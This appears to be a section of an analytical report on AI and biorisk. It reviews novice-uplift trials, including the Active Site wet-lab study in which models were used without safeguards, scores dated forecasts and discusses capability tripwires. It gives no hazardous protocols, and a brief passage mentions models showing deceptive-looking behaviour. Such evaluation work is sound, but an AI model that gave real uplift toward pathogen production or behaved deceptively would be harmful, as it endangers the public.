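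*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a December 2024 review by Peppin and colleagues, compared these two studies with the student exercise that had no internet group and with a test in which Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model. Anthropic did not give the number of participants or make clear whether the difference was significant. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific was involved in three of the four studies, so the four are less independent than they look.

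Peppin and colleagues' conclusion that existing models posed no immediate risk is stronger than the studies support. They summarize the three studies with an internet comparison as finding "a non-significant increase in risk," which is compatible with no effect or a modest one. Their position on the later stages of an attack was better supported, because all four studies ended with information or a written plan and did not require participants to make anything work.

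### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the first large trial in a real laboratory between June and August 2025. Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields, so many knew some theory.

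Hong's team randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block hazardous questions. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being assigned to a group. They then worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and participants had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

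There were five harmless tasks, which together resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Three formed the core: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Before the trial began, Hong's team had chosen success at all three as the main outcome. Four of the 77 people with models managed it (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6 percent). Chance could easily produce a difference that small. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rate for each task:

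| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |

The clearest sign of benefit was in growing cells, where people with models also succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants but reached it among the 128 who attended nearly every session (80 percent with models against 62.5 percent without, P = 0.025). As in the OpenAI study, significance depends on whether one corrects for multiple comparisons. OpenAI made the correction, but Hong's team, which tested four individual tasks, did not. The usual correction would have required a P value below 0.0125. Skeptics who accept OpenAI's correction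 should therefore discount this result, though defenders who reject it should still accept that the main outcome was null.

After seeing the data, the team pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. It estimates that a novice with AI would be about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 (about a quarter less likely) to 2.62 (more than twice as likely). The estimated probability that AI helps at all is about 85 percent. This analysis is less trustworthy than the main comparison because the team hadn't planned it before the trial, but it uses much more data than the results of the nine people who completed the core tasks.

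People with models also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked. These results are not independent, since anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. Still, they suggest that models helped people get started and get further, even if few finished.

### Too few successes to compare

When a task is so hard that almost everyone fails, a real difference between two groups is hard to detect. Statisticians call this a floor effect. Hong's team expected 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the model group to finish the core tasks, and 75 people per group would have been enough to detect a difference that large. The actual rate in the internet group was about a third of what they expected.

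A standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the success rate with the internet but no model, and p₂ is the rate with a model. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. If p₁ is 6.6 percent and models double it to 13.2 percent, a trial needs about 320 people per group. If p₁ were 20 percent and models doubled it, about 80 would be enough. The Active Site trial used a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit and lowers the 320 to about 250. That is still more than three times the number of people the trial had in each group.

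Hong's team made a similar calculation after the trial. They found that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 percent to about 12.4 percent.

The trial was much more informative about very large effects than about smaller ones, such as a doubling of a small success rate. Four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true success rate of roughly 2 to 13 percent. If the models had let 40 percent of novices finish, as the team assumed when planning the trial, there would almost certainly have been far more than four successes. So the belief that mid-2025 models could turn most beginners into competent virus-makers within eight weeks was wrong, at least for beginners like these.

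Neither group had to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or link the tasks into a single project, so their success rates do not estimate how often a real attacker would succeed.

### Unskilled hands or bad advice

Skeptics took the result as confirmation that a lack of tacit knowledge is what holds novices back. Some of the trial's other findings support them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. People who used models more did no better at growing cells than people who used them less. Between weeks two and eight, people with access to models became less confident that the models were helping, while people without access became more confident that a model would have helped.

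The cell-growing task is harder for skeptics to explain. Hong's team expected it to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet 55 percent of novices managed it using only the internet. This fits Jia and colleagues' claim that beginners can learn basic laboratory technique fairly quickly.

The best evidence about why the models didn't help more comes from *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026). It describes how SecureBio and RAND researchers reviewed participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. The researchers focused on a step in the DNA-assembly task that requires no manual skill, in which participants choose the right pieces and method before starting work.

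In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials appeared to have chosen the right ones. Only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that most had failed in the lab work. But many had requested several pieces, some right and some wrong. The notebooks showed that only 33 used the right pieces in their last attempt, and only 29 of those also used a suitable method. The success rate among people who started with a workable plan was therefore 41 percent (12 of 29), not 21 percent (12 of 56). Many of the failures that had looked like poor lab work were due to bad planning, and the models had often given bad advice.

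If all 60 had started with a workable plan and 41 percent of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people with models would have completed the task, or 32 percent, nearly twice the internet group's 18 percent. This estimate is probably too high, because people who recognized a good plan may also have been better at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues caution that nobody can know whether the others would have failed later for some other reason. The core sequence also includes producing the virus, which 82 percent of people with models failed to do. Still, the reanalysis shows that the null result does not isolate the strength of the tacit-knowledge barrier, because some participants never had a fair chance to encounter it.

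Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, described the same problem in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, saying that models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong." Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed people from Cold War weapons programs, said in the same article that users who need a model's help cannot tell when its advice is bad. If she is right, the protection that comes from novices following bad advice shrinks as models make fewer mistakes, because novices do not need to check advice that is correct.

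Torres thought the findings should temper concern about people with no scientific background. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, suggested that people with advanced biology degrees, whom the trial excluded, might gain more.

### The reply that the models were outdated

Defenders of the warnings could also answer that the trial had tested old models. Luca Righetti, another senior author, wrote for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that the trial was a "mid-2025 snapshot" and that four new frontier models had come out while it was running. Participants got access to two newer models, but GPT-5 became available only in the seventh week and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last. When the paper appeared in February 2026, its results could not be taken to describe the best systems then available.

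However, a newer model changes the expected result only if it is better at something that held participants back. The reanalysis offers some evidence of this. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the serious mistakes in the 2025 conversations, and that they cope much better with badly written questions. The second finding matters because novices often don't know what to ask. Torres had also observed that newer models seemed less likely to invent plausible but wrong DNA sequences.

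This is evidence about the quality of advice, which people still have to act on. Models also still make mistakes when they plan a whole project. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of designs and protocols for assembling DNA, the top-scoring model, GPT-6 Astra, reached only 30.6 percent. It failed 14 of the 50 protocol-writing tasks on all ten attempts. An experienced biologist would catch most of its errors, but a novice working alone might not.

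Studies since the trial do not fill the gap. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 study of eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, in which novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. They suggest that uplift may be much greater for digital work than for work with physical materials. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy rose from about 5 percent to 17 percent, so participants with a model still got most answers wrong. It also argues that only one of the task sets was plausibly relevant to misuse, and that its results were the least clear. The study doesn't show what happens in a laboratory, but it does rule out the broader claim that chatbots never give novices anything they can't get from a search engine.

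In November 2026, Reflection AI described a trial with 2026 models. Novices wrote plans for making a dangerous virus with help from either the company's own model, Beam, or another open-weight model, Kimi K3, and the company scored the plans on 14 points. Nobody did any laboratory work. The company concluded that neither model offers material uplift to novices, although it acknowledged that the group was small and included one extreme result. The trial cannot support such a firm conclusion. Comparing Beam with Kimi K3 can show which model helps more, but the two could score the same even if both helped a great deal.

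No published laboratory trial has yet tested whether 2026 models help novices. Active Site planned a follow-up to its trial for later in 2026, and Reflection AI was in the early stages of hands-on trials. Anthropic's trials, described in "How developers' thresholds have worked as tests," looked at written plans. The 2025 result may well be out of date, but no newer published laboratory trial has found the opposite.

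### How far a null result should move a belief

Whether a null result matters depends on how surprising it would be if the warning were true. For example, someone might give a 50 percent chance to the claim that models released by the end of 2027 will at least double novices' success on a set of laboratory tasks. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

An early trial then finds nothing. If the claim is false, a null result was very likely, say 95 percent, since false alarms happen about one time in 20. If the claim is true, a null result was still fairly likely, say 70 percent, because the early models might not have had the ability yet and the trial might have been too small. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

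0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.42.

Belief in the claim falls from 50 percent to about 42 percent. This is a small change, and a defender can reasonably remain worried.

Now suppose that a larger trial tests the best models near the end of 2027 and also finds nothing. The probability of a null result is only 30 percent if the claim is true, because the ability should be present by then, but still 95 percent if the claim is false. The defender's confidence in the claim therefore falls from 42 percent to about 19 percent. The defender has lost most of the original confidence, though neither trial refuted the claim.

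The size of the second drop in belief depends on the size of the trial. If 6.6 percent of people succeed using the internet alone, a trial would need roughly 250 people per group to limit the chance of missing a doubling of that rate to 30 percent. If researchers repeated the Active Site trial at its original size, that chance would be about 64 percent, and belief would fall only from 42 percent to 33 percent. Skeptics who want null results to be persuasive therefore have good reason to ask for bigger trials.

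The commenter who in 2023 expected better studies to confirm the danger "with high probability" would have to change their mind much more. Suppose the phrase means that a study has a 90 percent chance of a positive result if the danger is real. A single null result would then lower their belief in the danger from 50 percent to about 10 percent. They could avoid this only if they had said, before the result came in, that they meant studies of later models.

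If the claim has no date, a defender can say that a null result on any particular model is just as likely whether the claim is true or false. Both probabilities are then 95 percent, and belief stays at 50 percent however many null results there are. But a positive result is then also equally likely either way, so it can't support the claim. Under the earlier numbers for the dated claim, a positive early trial would have raised belief from 50 percent to about 86 percent.

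Righetti wrote that the result of the Active Site trial led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the result and one another's forecasts. The section "Dated forecasts that have come due" covers what they had predicted.

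### When the reply is fair and when it is an escape

If a 2025 model had doubled novices' success, a better model in 2026 would probably have helped at least as much, so the finding would still have mattered. A null result on the 2025 model leaves open whether the 2026 model would help. A defender can therefore treat an old positive result as more informative about new models than an old null result without being inconsistent, but must still give the null result some weight.

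The reply is fair when those making it identify what the old models got wrong and show evidence that newer ones get it right. Rodriguez and colleagues come close to this standard, because they found a specific failure in the 2025 conversations and checked later models for it. Their argument also leads to a prediction. If bad planning was a large part of the problem, novices with 2026 models should do noticeably better at assembling DNA than novices with the internet alone. If they don't, something else was holding them back, and even better advice is unlikely to change the result.

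The future-models defense becomes a way to dismiss any null result when its only evidence is that a newer model exists, since one nearly always will. Righetti wrote that the Active Site trial took four people more than a year, while AI companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. A defender who accepts only trials of the newest model therefore rules out, in practice, every trial that could count against their view.

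That delay is partly due to a shortage of skilled staff, which Righetti considers a bigger obstacle than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, which he compares with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another set of biology benchmarks. He proposes running trials about every six months, so that no result would be more than a few models out of date. He limits this proposal to releases that a company can reverse, which excludes open-weight models.

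Skeptics can also avoid being proved wrong by continuing to cite an old null result as if it covered new models. Hong's team warned against using their findings as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk," partly because novices will get better at using AI and other people will build tools on top of it. About 40 percent of participants with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing experiment is an obvious thing to show a model. More skilled users might have got more help, but people who uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so lack of skill as an explanation for the null result also needs a trial before anyone relies on it.

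## Dated forecasts that have come due

People on both sides have made dated predictions, and several of those dates have passed. Scoring these predictions is hard because a forecaster may give a deadline without saying how likely the event is, what would count as it happening, or who decides whether it happened.

### Amodei's two to three years

On 25 July 2023, Dario Amodei told a US Senate subcommittee that Anthropic and a group of biosecurity experts had spent six months studying whether language models could help people misuse biology. Some steps toward a weapon require specialist knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, wrote that current models could fill in some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably." He extrapolated to the models he expected in two to three years and saw "a substantial risk"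 that AI would be able to "fill in all the missing pieces" unless developers added suitable guardrails.

In the spoken version, transcribed in Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), Amodei left out the condition about guardrails and added that the change would enable "many more actors to carry out large scale biological attacks." Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, had already said that several witnesses put some of the worst biological dangers two years away, and that it "may be shorter." Indianapolis Business Journal's *AI leaders warn Congress the technology could be used to create bioweapons* reported only the early end of the range, "in as little as two years." The written version is the fairest one to score, since Amodei had time to choose its words. Its window ran from July 2025 to July 2026.

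Amodei based the forecast on a rough formula that multiplies the number of chips used to train an AI system by their speed and by the efficiency of the training algorithms to estimate the system's power. He thought the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and efficiency was doubling every year. Together, these rates would increase power about 6 to 20 times a year, or roughly 180 to 8,000 times over three years. The formula does not include how much growth a model would need to master any particular step in biology. For that part of the forecast, he relied on the judgment of his company and its experts.

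The condition about guardrails does not prevent a test, because testers can switch off a model's safeguards. The phrase "all the missing pieces" is a bigger problem, because Anthropic did not publish the list of steps and outsiders cannot check a model against it. Amodei offered senators a private briefing instead.

The newspaper's "as little as two years" looks wrong, at least for novices, because the two-year mark fell during the Active Site trial, in which models did not help more novices finish the core tasks. The three-year version has more support. A month before the three years were up, SecureBio's scientists were getting meaningful help from GPT-5.6 Sol without its safeguards, though no published laboratory trial has tested novices with 2026 models.

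Amodei was right that models would get much better at specialist biology, but there is no public evidence that they could fill in every missing step by July 2026. That lack of evidence doesn't refute him, since he predicted only a "substantial risk." If he meant a 30 percent chance, there was a 70 percent chance that models wouldn't reach that capability in time. The absence of any known AI-assisted attack by then doesn't count against him either, because his forecast was about what models would be able to do.

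### The virology test that models passed early

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. One question was when an AI model would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants expected this after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then ran the comparison and found that OpenAI's o3 could already match a top team in April 2025, within months of the survey.

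Participants had also estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3 percent, and it rose to 1.5 percent when they were asked to assume that a model had matched the top virologists by early 2026.

The two estimates fit together only if the experts thought early success was unlikely. If q is the chance a forecaster gives to early success and r is the risk without it, then

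0.3 = 1.5q + r(1 − q).

Since r cannot be negative, q can be at most 20 percent. This is only a rough check, because the medians of a group don't have to obey this equation as a single forecaster's answers do. Once the unlikely event happened, a consistent forecaster should have moved from 0.3 percent to about 1.5 percent.

After o3's result was public, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people, in connection with the Active Site trial, for the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their median was again 0.3 percent, not the 1.5 percent that experts had earlier forecast if a model achieved such a result, although the new question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. The second group may have been less worried than the first, or may not have heard about o3. Or the experts who said 1.5 percent may have treated the test as a sign of much broader progress, and the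 result may have seemed less alarming once a model had achieved it with no visible consequences.

If so, they owe an explanation, because a conditional warning is of little use if people reconsider the condition once it is met. They may have good reasons for doing so, since the Active Site trial suggests that a high score on the virology test does not translate directly into help for novices. The institute could find out by asking the original 68 participants again.

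The median expert in the first survey thought the yearly risk would rise to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. They thought it would fall back to 0.4 percent if leading models were also required to have closed weights and safeguards against misuse, and DNA suppliers were legally required to screen customers and orders. The 0.4 percent figure is easy to misuse as reassurance because it depends on protections that governments have not fully adopted.

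The risk estimates can be checked at the end of 2028, but a year without such an epidemic would do little to show whether the true risk was 0.3 or 1.5 percent, because that outcome is at least 98.5 percent likely either way.

### The laboratory gain that did not appear

The same 77 people, made up of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists, also predicted the main result of the Active Site trial before they could see it. The Forecasting Research Institute published median forecasts for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks:

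| Group | Internet only | With models | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 points |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

The forecast for the internet group was not far off. If the true success rate had been 12 percent, a group of 76 would still have five or fewer successes about 9 percent of the time. The other forecast missed by too much for luck to explain. With a true rate of 27 percent, four or fewer successes among 77 people would happen less than once in a million trials. Even at the superforecasters' 16 percent, that would happen only about once in 280.

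The virologists made the least accurate forecasts of both rates, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. They expected models to multiply the success rate by only about 1.3, while the superforecasters expected it to double, so the virologists overestimated novices in general more than they overestimated AI. With only 17 virologists, none of the differences between the groups was statistically significant, so the results are only weak evidence for preferring professional forecasters to specialists.

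The forecasts in the two surveys were wrong in opposite directions. Forecasters expected models to take at least five years longer than they did to match top virologists on a written test, but to help novices in a laboratory far more than they did. A defender of the warnings can cite only the first error to say that experts keep underestimating AI, and a skeptic can cite only the second to say that experts keep exaggerating it. Both errors make sense if the forecasters underestimated what models could answer and overestimated what beginners could do with the answers.

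Someone who extrapolated from capability trends would have predicted the virology test result better than the experts did, but would have predicted the trial result badly if they also assumed that novices would benefit in proportion. In 2025, the weak point in Amodei's forecast and others like it was the step from a model's score to a person's success, though a trial of newer models might give a different result.

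### Two older forecasts about bioterrorism

Disputes over dated warnings of biological attack predate chatbots. In December 2008, the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism published its report, *World at Risk*. The executive summary opens with a forecast that terrorists would "more likely than not" use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, unless the world community acted "decisively and with great urgency." The commission considered a biological weapon more likely than a nuclear one. The Arms Control Association called the prediction controversial and reported that one of the commission's members, Henry Sokolski, had criticized it.

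The forecast has a date and at least a minimum probability, which is more than many AI warnings have. But its supporters described the predicted event in different ways. The commission had concentrated on nuclear and biological weapons. *Statement of Senator Bob Graham*, by the commission's chairman, added chemical and radiological ones. The Belfer Center's *Testimony to the House Armed Services Committee* referred to a "successful" nuclear or biological attack. A terrorist attack with chlorine would therefore have fulfilled Graham's version but not the Belfer Center's.

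On any ordinary reading, the predicted event did not happen. By the end of 2013 no terrorist had used a nuclear weapon, and the only fatal incident in the 2015 analysis cited earlier, which covers the period up to 2014, was the anthrax letters of 2001. A determined defender could point to the letters containing ricin, a plant toxin, that a Mississippi man posted to President Obama and others in April 2013. They killed nobody, and he had sent them to frame a rival, but the forecast was only that someone would use a weapon in a terrorist attack, whether or not anyone died.

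The defender could also say that governments acted urgently enough to prevent an attack. The opening sentence set no standard for decisive action, so the word "unless" makes the forecast compatible with almost any outcome. Amodei's written condition about guardrails is less of a problem because people can test a model without its guardrails, whereas nobody can rerun five years of history without counterterrorism.

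Even without these escapes, one miss would not refute a forecast of "more likely than not," but it would worsen the forecaster's record. A 50 percent forecast of something that doesn't happen gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. Someone who relied on the historical rate of one fatal biological attack in 42 years would have given about 11 percent for a five-year period and scored about 0.01.

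In 2017, the astronomer Martin Rees bet the psychologist Steven Pinker $400 that "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting no later than 31 December 2020. He reasoned that by then thousands or even millions of people, including "individual weirdos," would be able to cause a biological disaster.

Covid-19 then caused far more than a million casualties in six months, so the bet between Martin Rees and Steven Pinker depended on whether the pandemic had started with a laboratory accident. Pinker explained in *Betting men* (2024) that neither man had expected such an ambiguous case or written rigorous criteria for it. They agreed early on that Rees would win if the virus had a laboratory origin. In June 2021, they were still discussing whether it was time to name a winner (Rees, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, 2021).

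In 2022 they adopted a rule from the forecasting site Metaculus. Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two of 11 named public health agencies had stated that a laboratory leak was the more likely origin. The science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both men, found in December 2024 that none had done so. One agency, Public Health England, no longer existed, and he thought that most of the agencies would never make such a statement, whatever the evidence. He argued that Rees had really won but would have to pay anyway.

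Pinker expected to win under the agreed rule, which favored him, but he told Ridley that he put the chance of a laboratory leak at 60 percent. A leak would favor Rees, who also thought the odds had shifted toward one. In *COVID's origins*, however, members of a World Health Organization advisory group write that they concluded in June 2025 that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin.

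The rule gave an answer by a deadline, as a betting rule must, but as Pinker acknowledged, it could not establish where the virus came from. Rees's wording was also weak because it combined two quite different events. Even a proven leak from a professional laboratory would have been poor evidence for his concern about lone individuals with dangerous skills.

A bet on an "AI-assisted biological attack" can be hard to settle even after an attack happens. If investigators find that the attacker had consulted a chatbot, one side will say that the chatbot made the attack possible, and the other that a search engine would have been enough. The bettors need to agree beforehand on who will decide, and on what happens to the bet if that person or body never does.

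### Predictions by skeptics

Skeptics of the AI warnings have seldom given dates. They mostly make claims about the present. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, for example, found that the language models of December 2024 posed no immediate risk. The Active Site trial partly tests that finding. It used newer and generally better models, so if those did not help novices finish the core tasks, the 2024 models probably would not have either. This supports the paper's conclusion for novices, but not for trained biologists.

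A skeptic who thought hands-on skill was the obstacle could have done very well in the trial survey. A forecast of 7 percent for both groups would have been more accurate than the median forecasts of the superforecasters and the virologists. But skeptics, like defenders, get credit only for forecasts they wrote down in advance.

Pinker is the clearest case of a skeptic who accepted a deadline, although his bet concerned biological disasters in general and not AI. He was on course to win under the agreed rule, even though his own estimate of how the pandemic began implied that the kind of disaster he bet against had, more likely than not, happened.

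Predicting that no attack will happen is also easy, because attacks are so rare that a few years without one would be likely even if AI had doubled the rate. A skeptic therefore deserves little credit for getting that prediction right, and would deserve much more for correctly predicting that a well-designed trial of the newest models would find no uplift.

### The forecasts compared

| Who | When | Claim | Test | Outcome | What the outcome shows |
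|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism | December 2008 | Terrorist use of a weapon of mass destruction "more likely than not" by the end of 2013, unless the world acts | Record of attacks | No nuclear attack and no fatal biological one | The estimate was probably too high, but one miss cannot refute it |
| Rees, against Pinker | 2017 | A million casualties from "bioterror or bioerror," starting by the end of 2020 | Statements by two of 11 health agencies by the end of 2024 | None by early December 2024 | Pinker was ahead under the rule; the origin of Covid-19 remains disputed |
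| Amodei | July 2023 | "Substantial risk" that models could supply all missing steps in two to three years, without guardrails | None named | Much better models; no public proof that they supply every step | Right about the direction; the full claim is unproven and has no probability to score |
| *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* | December 2024 | Current language models pose no immediate risk | None named; the 2025 trial is a partial check | No significant gain for novices | Supported for novices, untested for trained users |
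| Experts and generalists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | Before April 2025 | Models will match top virologists after 2030 | Virology Capabilities Test | o3 did so by April 2025 | Too late by at least five years; says nothing about laboratory work |
| Forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | From August 2025 | 12% of novices succeed without models, 27% with them | Active Site trial | 6.6% and 5.2% | Far too high for mid-2025 models; later models remain open |

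Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 trial forecasters answered again, knowing the result, and made new predictions that will come due. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. The median forecaster now expected 7 percent of novices with models to succeed if Active Site repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11 percent in a 2030 repeat.

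For 2026, the middle half of the forecasts ran only from 6 to 7.5 percent, or five to six people in a group of 77. Forecasters who had just overestimated the effect of AI may have moved their estimates too close to the last result. If 12 out of 77 people succeeded in a repeat, nearly all the forecasters would have guessed too low.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked the forecasters in advance how a different result would change their estimates. If a 2026 trial found that 25 percent of novices succeeded with models and 5 percent without, their median estimate of outbreak risk would rise from 0.3 percent to 0.7 percent. A fivefold gain in novices' success would therefore raise the estimated risk only a little more than twofold. That would make sense if about a third of the risk depended on what novices can do and the rest came from sources such as laboratory accidents, which the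 question also covered. A critic can dispute that share, but the forecasters have recorded which result would make them more worried, and by how much.

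## Proposals to tie warnings to capability thresholds

A capability threshold states what people should do if a model turns out to have a particular ability, instead of predicting when AI will become dangerous. A skeptic can accept such a statement and still expect that no model will ever meet the condition. But the statement can settle a dispute only if it specifies five things: the capability, a test for it, a passing score, the action that follows, and a result that would relax the action. Proposals most often omit the last of these, although the skeptics of 2023 said they would worry less about early rules if they believed good test results would loosen them.

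### One threshold in five parts

The trial described earlier, with 200 novices in each group, can serve as an example.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Capability | A model helps novices complete laboratory work that usually defeats them |
| Test | 200 novices use the model without its safeguards and 200 use only the internet, on the same harmless tasks |
| Passing score | The success rate with the model is at least 10 percentage points higher |
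| Action | The developer does not publish the weights, and offers the model only behind safeguards that outside experts have tried and failed to break |
| Relaxing result | A gain below 10 points frees that model, and any other that scores no higher on a named benchmark |

A trial like this could take a year, so the developer also needs a rule for the meantime. For up to 18 months, it might withhold the weights of any model that passes the benchmark. The hold would expire if nobody had run the trial by then. This deadline would give people who want the restriction a reason to fund the trial, which they would have reason to avoid if the hold were open-ended.

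The passing score is reliable only when the true gain is clearly large or clearly small. If 20 percent of novices succeed with the internet alone, the trial will rarely miss a true gain of 20 points, but it will miss one of 15 points about 13 percent of the time, and a true gain of 5 points will trigger the action about 12 percent of the time. Both sides also have to agree on how many trials count, because a developer whose model gives a true gain of 15 points would have a 34 percent chance of getting at least one trial in three that misses the gain.

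### If-then commitments and tripwires

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, helped develop if-then commitments in 2023 and explained them in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under such a commitment, if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are. Karnofsky calls the triggering capability a tripwire.

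His main example concerns someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. A model crosses the tripwire if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer could then offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice. It would also have to store the weights where terrorists were highly unlikely to obtain them, and if it could not do both, it should not keep the model.

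Karnofsky presents this as a compromise. People who think the danger is close can expect protections soon, while those who think it is remote can expect to pay for little more than testing. A skeptic who is confident that no model will cross the tripwire should therefore expect the commitment to cost little. A skeptic who still refuses must object to something more specific that the two sides can argue about, such as the quality of the test or the cost of the protections.

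In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) says a good tripwire should involve a plausible route to very large damage (a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion). The protections should be hard enough to need preparation, the capability might emerge fairly soon, and testers should be able to design a test from its description. He also sets a separate tripwire for state programs, which a model would cross if it could bring several moderately resourced programs up to the level of a well-resourced team of top experts in 2023. Because the tripwires are separate, evidence about one kind of user can't be used to support a claim about the other.

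The 10 percent success rate in the novice example does not measure uplift, because if 10 percent of novices could succeed with the internet alone, even a useless model would meet the threshold. Karnofsky's ideal experiment includes a control group, so it would be easy to require a minimum gain over that group. The example also lets a developer proceed once its protections are ready, but it includes no finding that would show that the protections are unnecessary.

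Karnofsky concedes that testers will probably never be able to rule out a tripwire capability completely. He also suggests that early voluntary commitments could include an escape clause for a developer whose less careful rival is about to overtake it. He does not settle whether a risk that justifies guarding a closed model would also justify giving up the benefits of publishing an open model's weights. If it would not, guarding a closed model and withholding an open one need different passing scores.

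*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes that people act as though they had written commitments in 2020, and argues that AI models have since met or nearly met the conditions they would likely have set, such as behavior that looks deceptive. People do get used to abilities that would once have alarmed them. But anyone who writes a condition afterwards can choose one that models have already met, so this approach has the same fault that critics found in the early bioweapon studies.

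### A human expert in place of a future model

The Carnegie Endowment paper describes a partial substitute for a trial with a future model, in which a human expert plays the part of the model. Only one of two groups of novices would be able to exchange messages with the expert throughout their work. If that group still failed, a model that only matched the expert's advice would probably not help them succeed either. If they succeeded, the trial would show that good advice can overcome the obstacle, whether or not any model can yet provide it.

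This proposal answers the charge of unfalsifiability more directly than the others, because it lets researchers test part of a claim about future models before those models exist. If the novices failed with an expert's help, a model that knew more than any single expert might still help them succeed. Nor would their success with the expert show when a model will reach the expert's level. The paper reported in 2024 that some groups were working on such experiments but could not share the details. It also suggested using the transcripts as cheap tests of whether a model answers the novices' questions as well as the expert did.

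### The National Academies and early signs in data

For biological design tools, the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) recommends an "if-then" strategy that differs from Karnofsky's. The report assigns the work to the US Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute. The strategy starts with data because developers need suitable data to train a capable biological model. If researchers collect a certain dataset, officials should watch for a certain capability, and if that capability appears, they should watch for a certain output.

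In one published if-then example, officials should evaluate whether AI models can predict or design the severity of viral disease if data that clearly link it to viral sequences become available. In another, they should assess the risk of bioweapon development if a model could "predictably generate a novel replication-competent virus." The published examples all call for monitoring or assessment rather than restrictions. The National Academies call for thresholds that would trigger both assessment and mitigation, but do not set any.

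The bacteriophage experiment with Evo shows why thresholds need to be specific. The National Academies had found that no available tool could design a virus from scratch. Whether the later Evo result met the condition depends on whether a 5 percent success rate is "predictable" and whether viruses that infect only bacteria count. Skeptics and defenders could each read the condition to suit themselves, which specifying a success rate and a class of virus would have prevented.

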